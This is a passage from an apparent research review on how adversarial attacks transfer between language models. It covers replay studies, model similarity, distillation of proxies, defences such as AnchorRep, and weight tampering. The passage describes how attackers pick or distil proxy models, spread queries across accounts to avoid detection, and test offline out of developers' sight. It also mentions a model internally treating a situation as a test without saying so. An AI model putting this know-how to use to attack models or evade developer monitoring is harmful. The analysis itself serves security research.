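How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it was found on. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1 per cent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25 to 64 per cent of the time on more vulnerable models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, also highlights this asymmetry.

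This asymmetry makes an open proxy less useful to an attacker. The open models in the competition were generally easier to attack than those from Anthropic and OpenAI, so attacks developed on them would have to transfer from an easier target to a harder one, the direction that works least. An open proxy might still be good enough against a poorly defended closed model.

Hofer and colleagues also cite 95 attacks from the competition that worked on Qwen but on no closed model as evidence of a barrier between open and frontier models. Dziemian and colleagues released those attacks as examples that had failed to transfer, so the number doesn't show what share of all Qwen attacks failed. The replay results are better evidence, though participants could adapt what worked on one model for use on another, which may have made attacks look more transferable. Many attacks also failed when the organisers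 replayed them on the model they had originally beaten, so a failure on a new model may be partly due to chance.

In some tests, attacks rarely transfer between models. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks that tried to make payment agents send money without permission, testing agents that ran on 14 different models. Only 83 attacks beat any model at the difficulty levels where the agent's instructions didn't tell it to comply. Of these, 43 beat exactly one model, and none beat more than five. Switching models would probably have protected a company from a known attack, but not from attacks in general.

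### Results on newer models

The latest closed models resist replayed attacks even better. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and uses the results to test models that weren't among the targets. Anthropic published one such test in September 2026, using 1,804 attacks chosen because they transferred well between models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.4 per cent against Claude Opus 5. With 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 4.8 per cent for Opus 5. It was 9.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 per cent for most of the rest.

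These figures describe whole systems, because Anthropic's general misuse filters were on and about 23 per cent of requests to Fable 5.1 went to an older Claude model, which did no worse against the attacks. The test also doesn't isolate transfer from open models, because the competitions included closed targets. Developers may have trained against attacks like these, since Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the data on its own models. A new attack developed on an open model might therefore succeed more often than an old one from the competition.

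Attacks found on a close relative succeed more often against these models. In another test, Anthropic found attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and replayed them on newer models that control a web browser. With extra safeguards off, the attacks succeeded in 6.0 per cent of attempts on Fable 5, 2.1 per cent on Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent on Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, only one attack succeeded on any of the four models tested.

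In coding tasks, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on new ones. It succeeded in 2.7 per cent of attempts on Opus 5, but with 200 attempts per scenario it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. A stronger attacker, trained for longer, succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts on Opus 5 and 19 per cent on Sonnet 5. Both attackers were trained on the test scenarios, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. Even so, a near-zero success rate for replayed attacks doesn't mean that a model is secure.

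Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reached a similar conclusion about their own models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They note that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks transferred from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built an attacker from a group of AI agents that search together for attacks, using the target's outputs. With at most 320 attempts per scenario, it succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios and against three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in 99.

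Kurakin and colleagues measured the 34 per cent with the defences outside the model turned off, and their attacks aimed at harmless but unwanted actions. They did this to separate the ability to ignore planted instructions from knowledge of what is dangerous. The figure therefore isn't a rate for harmful actions on Google's deployed service.

The attacker's ability also made a large difference. With 150 attempts directly against the same model, agents running on Gemini 4 Argon beat it in 13 per cent of scenarios, while those running on the open models did so in between 0 and about 3 per cent.

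### Studies that found strong transfer

Jailbreaks have transferred more often than injections in some studies. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) optimised jailbreaks on an open model and reports success rates often above 80 per cent on other open models. It attributes this to the training data and methods that open models often share. The jailbreaks also succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant closed model tested. This is the clearest evidence against a general barrier to transfer from open to closed models, although Haiku is the smallest model in its family and larger ones might resist better.

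*JailBound* (2026) found the same ordering of models. Its jailbreaks, built on Qwen2.5-14B, succeeded between 24 and 57 per cent of the time on Llama and Qwen models. Rates were lowest on Anthropic and OpenAI models, with Gemini models in between. The study also compared two ways of choosing which prompts to transfer. The prompts tuned most aggressively to the source model did worse on other models, which the study suggests is because they exploited peculiarities of the source. If so, optimising an attack for a proxy could make it less useful against the real target.

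A model trained to jailbreak one model can also succeed against others. *MJ* (2026) trained an attacker model to jailbreak others through conversation, using the open model gpt-oss-20b for practice. Without further training, it succeeded about 98 per cent of the time against both GPT-4.1-mini and the open DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This supports the idea that attackers can prepare on open models. But the attacker model has a new conversation with each target, so the result doesn't show that any particular text would work on both. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small model from 2025, and a recent flagship could be much harder to jailbreak.

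### Why the rates are hard to compare

Success rates for attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 vary widely between tests, which measure different things. Participants in Gray Swan's competition succeeded in 1.3 per cent of attempts. The rate was 8.4 per cent in *INFUSE* (2026), another test of indirect prompt injection, and 52.4 per cent for the transferred jailbreaks.

Some of the variation comes from how success is judged. In *INFUSE*, a language model judged an average of 19.6 per cent of attacks successful across all the models, while fixed rules counted 15.4 per cent. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) used two judges to score the same 14,560 runs. Their rates of full success were close, at 5.6 and 5.3 per cent, but rose to 7.6 and 12.6 per cent respectively when partial compliance also counted.

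A lenient judge can exaggerate success most on the hardest targets, where there are few real successes and many failures to misread. Hofer and colleagues used an AI judge to guide TAP and compared its verdicts with what had actually happened. It missed no successful attacks. But only 52.3 per cent of those it called successful on Qwen3-4B had really worked, and only 29.4 per cent on GPT-5. If a judge misses nothing, then

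$$\text{reported rate} = \frac{\text{true rate}}{\text{precision}}$$

where precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. This judge would have overstated success by a factor of 1.9 on Qwen and 3.4 on GPT-5, making GPT-5 look less secure than it was. Hofer and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting only actions that took place.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

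$$1-(1-p)^k$$

VentureBeat reports that one kind of attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first try. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95 per cent of the time. But even after 200 attempts, the success rate was only 78.6 per cent, which suggests that some test cases are much harder than others and that repeating an attack doesn't always help. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.

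Organisers can also describe the same competition with very different numbers. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants in its earlier contest, in spring 2025, made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times, which is 3.4 per cent. The Decoder gives an average success rate of 12.7 per cent, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) refers to success rates near 100 per cent. The highest figure makes sense if it means that participants eventually beat every model, but it would be misleading as the chance that a given attack works. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks in that contest transferred between models.

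Models can be strong against one type of attack and weak against another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct injections but 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Cisco (2026) describes a model with a headline rate of 2.19 per cent that failed on 11.16 per cent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), success against GPT-4o ranged from 30 to 100 per cent depending on the attacker's goal. An average across attack types therefore depends on the mix of types tested, just as an average transfer rate depends on how many attacks came from strong models and how many from weak ones.

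A test can count a jailbreak as successful even if it gives the attacker nothing useful. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic investigated a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. This is the company's own judgement, but a test that treats any answer other than a refusal as a success would have counted those outputs.

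FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) avoids some of these problems by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated costs for the four models tested in July 2026 differed by a factor of more than 100. The testers found no jailbreak that worked across such requests for less than an estimated $14,000 on either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

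## Whether similar models share weaknesses and how similar a proxy can be made

Replay tests measure how often attacks transfer but don't show why. According to premise 3, attacks transfer because the models are alike inside. If so, attackers could improve their chances by choosing a proxy that closely resembles the target, or by training one to resemble it, as premise 4 suggests they can.

In research on open models, closely related models tend to share weaknesses, and training one model to imitate another makes attacks transfer better between them. But among models from different families, similarity does not reliably predict whether attacks transfer. No one seems to have published a measurement of how closely any open model resembles a leading closed one internally.

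### How well similarity predicts transfer

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. It used an existing collection of 10,329 adversarial inputs, which applies 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests. Every model answered every input ten times, for a total of more than two million answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was, so a vague or garbled answer scored low even if the model hadn't refused.

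An attack's strength on the source model is the average of its ten scores, and its success on the target is the highest of the ten:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max_j s_j$$

If a model gives nine useless answers and one that scores 0.8, the attack has a strength of 0.08 but a success of 0.8. Angell and colleagues counted an attack as working on the target if its success was at least 0.5, so one harmful answer in ten was enough.

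The similarity score for two models was their nearest-neighbour overlap, computed on 10,000 harmless instructions with 100 neighbours for each. The chance level was about 0.005. Using harmless instructions kept the models' refusals from affecting the score. A score of 0.5 means that two models share about 67 of each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours, and higher scores were rare.

For each pair of models, they then calculated an AUROC, which here is the probability that a random attack that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a random attack that failed on the target. Suppose four attacks have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 on the source, and only the 0.9 and 0.5 attacks work on the target. The success is stronger in three of the four possible pairings of a success with a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75.

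No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. An attacker with a very similar proxy could therefore expect the attacks that work best on the proxy to be the most likely to work on the target. Even if no similar open model existed, a developer couldn't assume that its model was safe from transferred attacks.

AUROC measures how well an attacker can predict which attacks will transfer, and it doesn't depend on how many do. If only one attack in 10,000 works on the target, the AUROC is still 1 as long as that attack was the strongest on the source. So the finding is consistent with the very low transfer rates to leading closed models.

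There is also less evidence than the paper's count of 380 pairs suggests. That count treats each direction of transfer separately, but two models are equally similar in both directions and Angell and colleagues averaged the two AUROCs, so there are only 190 distinct pairs. They concluded that the relationship between similarity and transfer gets stronger with scale because it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six models were that large, which makes 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. They also measured similarity at the depth where it best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

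### Why the pattern differs between families

Very similar models are often closely related, which makes it hard to tell whether similarity itself causes shared weaknesses. Two Llama models share much of their training data, and the same developer trained both on what to refuse. They could have the same weaknesses for those reasons even if the similarity of their activations played no part. According to *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), Li and colleagues (2025) found that overlapping training data drives both similarity and transfer.

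The same jailbreaks could also succeed or fail on two models because the models have similar ability, even if they share no flaw in how they refuse. For example, some jailbreaks encode the request or translate it into a rare language, and these fail on any model too weak to understand them.

Wertheizer and colleagues grouped models into families by architecture and analyzed pairs within a family separately from pairs in different families. They took attacks found on one model by GCG, the gradient-based search described earlier, and recorded how often those attacks worked on another. Within families, the rank correlation between this rate and the models' CKA on harmful requests was 0.91. Between families, it was −0.34, so attacks transferred slightly less between more similar models. The reversal was clearer with RSA, where the correlations were 0.74 and −0.69, and it also appeared with two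 other measures.

The most likely explanation is that the target's own defences matter more than similarity when the models are unrelated. If one badly defended model had unusual activations, attacks from every other model would work on it, so low similarity would go with high transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues' Mistral model may be a case like this, since 36 per cent of transferred attacks worked on it before they added a defence. NIST's taxonomy also cites the target's vulnerability as one of the two alternative causes of transfer.

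These correlations come from only about a dozen models, and the researchers left out some that they considered outliers. The studies also differ in that Angell and colleagues measured how predictable transfer was using harmless instructions, while Wertheizer and colleagues measured how frequent it was using harmful requests. Still, the reversal suggests that part of Angell and colleagues' trend comes from pairs of related models. It also means that an attacker who could rank unrelated open models by their similarity to a target might gain nothing by picking the most similar one.

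### Training a proxy to imitate the target

To see whether similarity causes transfer, researchers need to change it and look at what happens. Angell and colleagues did this by distillation, training a student model on a teacher's answers and treating the teacher as the target. They used three pairs from different families:

| Teacher (target) | Student (proxy) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
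| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B |
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B |

The students learned from the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the training also included examples of each student's own refusals. The researchers never sent the teachers a harmful request, because a real attacker might avoid doing so for fear of being noticed.

Similarity rose quickly in all three pairs and then levelled off. For the Gemma teacher and its Qwen student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so they shared about 59 of each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours instead of 44. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the instructions used to measure similarity came from the same collection as those used for training.

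Attacks that were strong on the student also transferred better to the teacher after distillation than before, whatever threshold the researchers used for a strong attack. This was true of both the fixed collection of jailbreaks and new attacks that they optimised using the student's weights.

Angell and colleagues conclude that the added similarity caused the added transfer. Their experiment is better evidence for this than a correlation, and the students couldn't have copied the teachers' refusals directly, since they never saw any. But a student that has learned to follow instructions and phrase its answers as the teacher does may be vulnerable to the same attacks for that reason, and its activations may become more similar as a side effect. Transfer also didn't rise in step with similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only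 one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

The measure of transfer is also a problem, because it averages success over the attacks that were strong on the student, and that set changes as the student changes. If distillation made the student harder to jailbreak, the attacks that remained strong would be more potent and would work better on most targets. A more convincing experiment would also include the same student trained on a third model's answers. If attacks on that student transferred just as well to the original target, the improvement would not be due to imitating that particular target.

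Whatever the cause, an attacker can use harmless answers from the target to make a better proxy. It is much less clear how far this extends to leading closed models. Every target in the study was an open model with at most 70 billion parameters, and those in the distillation experiment had at most 27 billion. The students were about two fifths to nine tenths the size of their teachers, whereas an attacker's student might be a tiny fraction of the size of a leading closed model. Angell and colleagues also found that distilling one Llama model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity, and they suggest that a model's capacity limits how closely it can match another.

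A student model would also not learn about separate safeguards such as classifiers. Angell and colleagues recommend such safeguards for this reason. An attacker could still imitate a model that had been trained to refuse more firmly.

### What a transferable attack changes inside a model

A similarity score describes two models' activations in general, but a jailbreak only has to change the decision to refuse. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for changes in the activations of four open models, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, that predict whether an attack will transfer. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran GCG 100 times from different random starts, which produced 10,000 mostly meaningless suffixes per model. They added each suffix to the 99 requests it had not been optimised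 for, making 990,000 combinations per model.

The best predictor was what they call the push, which is how far the added text moves the activation away from refusal. If $r$ is the model's refusal direction and $h$ is the activation at the end of the request, then

$$\text{push} = h(\text{request})\cdot r - h(\text{request with added text})\cdot r$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the unit refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8), and a harmful request at (4, 7) had a projection of 8.0. If the added text moves the activation to (3, 4), the projection falls to 5.0, so the push is 3.0. The activation also moves by 1.0 at right angles to the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues measured the push, this sideways movement, and how strongly the request pointed towards refusal before they added the text.

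A larger push made success more likely in all four models. By itself, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by between about 4 (in Llama 3.2) and 35 (in Llama 2). Sideways movement also predicted success by itself, but after adjusting for the other factors its effect was smaller, and negative in two of the models. Requests that pointed more strongly towards refusal were harder to jailbreak in three of the four. The similarity in meaning between the request an attack was built for and the one it was tried on explained at most 5 per cent of the variation in success.

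Most of these results concern transfer between requests within one model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Attacks transferred better from Llama, the harder model to jailbreak, to Qwen than in the other direction. The same asymmetry appeared in Gray Swan's competition. From Llama to Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 4. From Qwen to Llama, no factor was statistically significant, probably because so few attacks worked.

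They also changed the search to reward a larger push. In Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 1.4 per cent to 2.1 per cent at the best of six settings, but rewarding push too heavily lowered it to about 1 per cent. The gain is small, but it suggests that a larger push helps cause success.

These results suggest a plausible mechanism for premise 3. An adversarial text works when it moves the target's activations away from refusal, so it should transfer between two models if it moves their activations in corresponding ways. For this to happen, the models must share a refusal direction and also react similarly to the unusual text that moves them along it. High overlap on harmless instructions is weak evidence that they do. Without the target's weights, an attacker can measure this shift only in the proxy.

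### Making a model less similar

If similarity causes transfer, a developer should be able to protect a model by making it less like others. Wertheizer and colleagues designed their defence, AnchorRep, to do this. They kept a second open model unchanged as an anchor, then trained a small set of extra weights for the defended model that reduced its CKA with the anchor on 30 harmful requests.

Reducing similarity alone stopped nearly all attacks but also garbled ordinary answers, so the researchers added other training goals. One moved the activations for harmful requests towards refusal, while others kept the model's handling of harmless requests nearly unchanged.

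The defence was tested on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using GCG attacks optimised on other models. Without the defence, 36 per cent of the attacks worked on Mistral, the most vulnerable model, but with it at most 1.1 per cent worked on any model. On a different set of harmful requests, where fewer attacks transferred to begin with, the average success rate across models fell from 5.3 to 2.7 per cent.

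AnchorRep's side effects were moderate compared with those of other defences, one of which garbled 77 per cent of a Llama model's harmless answers. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, AnchorRep changed the refusal rate by between −8 and +6 percentage points, depending on the model. On another such test, one model's refusal rate rose by 13 points. The defended models also sometimes gave fluent answers to harmful requests that contained nothing usable, such as a description of an invented device.

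One experiment casts doubt on whether the attacks failed because of lower similarity. Wertheizer and colleagues varied how much weight Mistral's training gave to reducing similarity and kept the other training goals fixed.

| Weight on reducing similarity | CKA with anchor on harmful requests | Transferred attacks that worked (%) | Change in refusals of harmless requests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
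| None | 0.58 | 0.0 | +32 |
| Low | 0.54 | 0.0 | +76 |
| Medium (the version they chose) | 0.28 | 1.1 | +4 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.5 | +49 |

When training put no weight on reducing similarity, the model was twice as similar to the anchor as the chosen version was, yet none of the transferred attacks worked. The other training goals must have been enough to stop them, most likely the one that moved harmful requests towards refusal. At a medium weight, the similarity goal mainly prevented needless refusals.

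AnchorRep reduced both similarity and transfer, but the experiments don't show that lower similarity caused the drop in transfer. Supporters of the similarity explanation can point to two results. CKA on the attack texts themselves was about 0.35 both in the chosen version and in the one with no similarity goal, so the similarity that matters may have been equally low in both. Reducing similarity also stopped attacks when it was the only goal, but that version garbled ordinary answers, and a model that can't answer harmless questions properly can't give much useful help with harmful ones.

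The defence was also weaker against attacks that work through meaning. Wertheizer and colleagues ran TAP, the search in which a language model rewrites the attacks, directly against Llama-3. It succeeded 42 per cent of the time with the defence and 50 per cent without it. A developer that made its model unusual could therefore still face attacks in ordinary language.

### Which proxies an attacker can get without theft

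The evidence suggests roughly the following ranking of possible kinds of proxy. The order of the middle two is especially uncertain.

| Proxy | Likely similarity to the target | Availability when the target is a leading closed model |
|---|---|---|
| The base model the target was built from, or its predecessor | Highest | Usually closed as well |
| A distilled imitation of the target | Medium | Requires many of the target's answers |
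| An open model from the same developer | Medium | Depends on the developer |
| An unrelated open model | Lowest | Free to download |

Models built from the same base can be similar enough to be vulnerable to most of the same attacks, as Gupta and colleagues found with fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. So if a company adapts an open model and sells access to the result, attackers can download the original and use it as an excellent proxy.

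A model can also share weaknesses with its predecessor. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The predecessor of a leading closed model is normally closed too, so an attacker can't inspect its activations, but can look for attacks by querying it while it remains on sale. Anthropic's tests with attacks found on Claude Opus 4.7 illustrate this.

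Models built on the same base don't necessarily share weaknesses. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, added a small set of extra weights to three open chat models, from the Qwen, Llama and Vicuna families, to make automated searches for jailbreaks fail. One search method found texts that jailbroke the original models for between 38 and 89 per cent of harmful requests, but texts optimised on the originals had a success rate of zero against the adapted versions.

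This is limited evidence against using a base model as a proxy, because Du and colleagues designed the adaptation to defeat such attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning has other aims and might leave most weaknesses in place. The success rate they report also excludes jailbreaks that carry a traceable mark planted by the defence, so some of the texts may have worked without being counted. Still, a small change to the weights seems able to block attacks that worked on an almost identical model, and the developer of a closed model could make such a change without telling anyone.

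Of the closer proxies, an open model from the same developer is the easiest to get, if one exists. Google publishes Gemma alongside its closed Gemini models, and OpenAI publishes gpt-oss alongside its closed GPT models. But most evidence that related models share weaknesses comes from open models of different sizes in one family, such as Hofer and colleagues' Qwen models. A developer's open and closed models may differ much more in their training data and safety training. The attacker model in *MJ* practised on gpt-oss-20b and did no better against another OpenAI model than against one from DeepSeek, but it nearly always succeeded against both, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

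The advantage of a distilled imitation is that an attacker can make one of any model that answers questions. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, distillation made unrelated models more similar, but rarely, if ever, as similar as the closest pairs in their collection. It barely changed the similarity of two models that were already related, which suggests that a true relative is at least as good a proxy as an imitation. Unrelated open models rank last as proxies because attacks on them have transferred so poorly to the best-defended closed models, although they may be good enough for attacking less well-defended ones.

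The closest proxies are therefore mostly unavailable when the target is a leading closed model, and the quality of the rest is uncertain. This weakens premise 4 for the models whose weights a thief would most want.

### Imitations of leading closed models

Distillation is a common and often legitimate way to produce a cheaper model, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorised from adversarial uses. Adversarial distillation is now widespread, according to the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) mentioned at the start.

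The warning alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies describe this extraction as the core of the companies' development strategy. To get around regional restrictions, the companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries. Some also extracted the models' written reasoning, which contains more information than a final answer.

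Some of these imitations are open models. The agencies say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. An attacker who wanted a proxy for Fable 5 might therefore be able to download a model already trained on its answers.

The accusations are disputed, and the warning's dates are inconsistent. China's embassy called similar claims in an April 2026 White House memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models it targeted. OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The companies' accusations make it more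 likely that large campaigns took place, though both have a commercial interest in the matter.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the internal representations of these imitations and the originals. An outsider couldn't make one, because it requires the closed model's activations. Anthropic could, by downloading Kimi K3 and running the same prompts through it and Fable 5. Just Security points out that even the effect of imitation on capabilities is hard to measure from outside. Two models can also be equally good at programming but differ in what they refuse.

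The resemblance may be limited, because the companies wanted particular skills, such as coding, mathematics and using tools, and did not need to reproduce the way a model refuses. They also drew on several developers' models at once. Moonshot AI's alleged sources include Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, so Kimi K3 may be a blend instead of a close copy of any one. However, Angell and colleagues' student models became more like their teachers without seeing any refusals, and the campaigns allegedly collected far more than the 52,000 answers used in that experiment. More data might not increase the similarity much, though, since it levelled off before the students had seen all 52,000 answers.

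The imitations also seem easier to attack than the strongest closed models. Kurakin and colleagues' swarm of agents successfully attacked Kimi K3 in nearly every scenario, but Gemini 4 Argon in only about a third. Attacks tend to transfer poorly from weakly defended models to strongly defended ones, so Kimi K3 could be a poor proxy for the strongest closed models even if its activations were fairly similar to theirs.

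An attacker who wanted a proxy for a particular model could do better by distilling from that model alone, and might need much less data than a company copying its capabilities. The agencies recommend that developers watch for unusually heavy use and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would also make any proxy trained on those answers less faithful. These measures depend on developers spotting the distiller. If tens of thousands of harmless questions were enough, as they were with the small models that Angell and colleagues tested, an attacker could spread them over many accounts and weeks, which would be much harder to notice than the campaigns in the warning.

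## What the exact weights would add for an attacker

Premise 5 is that an attacker who already has a good proxy would gain little from the target's exact weights. The case against it is that a thief could build attacks on the target itself, read its activations, test attacks where the developer can't see them, and look for weaknesses that no other model has. But the thief would have only one part of the deployed system, and would still have to turn any discovery into text to use it against that system.

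### What a thief could do that the owner of a proxy couldn't

An attack built on a proxy has to work on a different model, and it rarely works on the best-defended closed models. A thief avoids this problem because the stolen copy and the deployed model compute the same activations when given the same text. A text that gets past the copy's refusals should therefore get past the deployed model's too, usually but not always, because a model's output is partly random.

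Having GPT-5's weights would remove the transfer gap, but GPT-5 would still be harder to attack than Qwen3-4B, the small model on which Hofer and colleagues built their attacks. A thief shouldn't expect the same success rate and would have to find attacks that work on GPT-5. Gradients may not help much with that, since even on Qwen, a search that used only the model's replies did better than one that used gradients.

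Readable activations could also help an attacker compare failed attempts. Two failed attempts look the same from outside because both end in a refusal, but someone with the weights can use a measure such as Ball and colleagues' push to see that one of them moved the model most of the way towards answering.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives an example of what someone with internal access can find in a closed model. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Turning down that one feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

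This is causal evidence about refusal inside a closed model, which the studies of refusal directions lacked. But it is preliminary, and the researchers compare it to results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting. An attacker with an open proxy could look for a similar feature in the proxy, but couldn't check whether Claude has one.

Some tools for reading activations are built from the target's weights. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the target model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 with this method found cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. An outsider can't build this tool for a closed model. But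 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions for popular open models, so an attacker who uses one of those models as a proxy doesn't have to train the tool.

The exact weights would let an attacker test attacks offline, an advantage that MITRE emphasises in its entry on full model access. The entry lists both crafting attacks and verifying them. A proxy is suitable for crafting, but an attacker who tests on a proxy learns only that the attack works on the proxy. Suppose one candidate text in 10,000 works on the target. An attacker using the public service would need about 10,000 attempts on average, nearly all of them refused, and the developer could notice and ban the accounts. A thief with enough hardware to run the model could make the same attempts without the developer seeing them.

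An attacker can sometimes hide from the victim without stealing the weights. Many companies build applications on models that they rent from a developer. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* notes that these applications share the model's vulnerabilities, so an attacker can look for jailbreaks through the developer's interface and then use them on an application. The application's owner can't see the practice attempts but the model's developer can, so stealing the weights would mostly help the attacker hide from the developer.

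Some weaknesses seem to be specific to one model, since about half of the successful attacks in *APort Vault* beat only one model. The weights might help a thief find such weaknesses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons, the small units inside a layer, in open models before and after fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the fine-tuned models, including backdoors, which are responses that only a particular trigger sets off. A thief would need the earlier version of the model to make the same comparison, and an accidental weakness may be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

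### What tampering reveals that input tests miss

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues measured how much more a tester can get out of a model by altering its internals. They tested versions of one open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They made 64 versions using eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology, and added one unlearned version that other researchers had released. They also tested nine existing versions, eight of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests.

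They attacked the models with five methods that change only the input and six "model tampering" methods that change the activations or the weights. They measured recovered knowledge with a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. The table shows accuracy for the original model and for the best version from four of the unlearning methods.

| Model or unlearning method | No attack (%) | Best input attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) |
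|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Representation rerouting best balanced forgetting with general ability. It lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points. The best input attack recovered 2 of those points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. A tester who tried only inputs would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. The method that best resisted tampering, in the last row, damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluent text.

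For the unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best input attack in 64 of 65 cases. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the researchers defending the models had not seen, in 60 cases. On the models trained to refuse, fine-tuning also tended to beat input attacks. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide knowledge of cyberattacks rather than remove it.

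These results show what someone with the weights can make a model do. Fine-tuning a stolen copy, like erasing its refusal direction, does not change the deployed model.

The large gap between the table's last two columns comes from editing the model. The columns don't compare an outsider with a thief, because two of the five input methods, including GCG, used the weights to choose their text. Even with that help, the best input attack on the rerouted model recovered only 2 points.

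A thief might still learn something about the deployed copy by tampering with the stolen one. Several kinds of tampering worked best on the same unlearned models as input attacks did. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. When Che and colleagues predicted how well each model would withstand its worst input attack, adding tampering results to the input results raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

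That is useful to a developer who wants a cautious estimate of the risk before release, but an attacker would learn only that a working text may exist, not what it is. The correlations also come from versions of a single small model, and they were weaker for the UK institute's private attack. The researchers found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation in the refusal tests, which included only nine models.

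### From an internal change to a usable text

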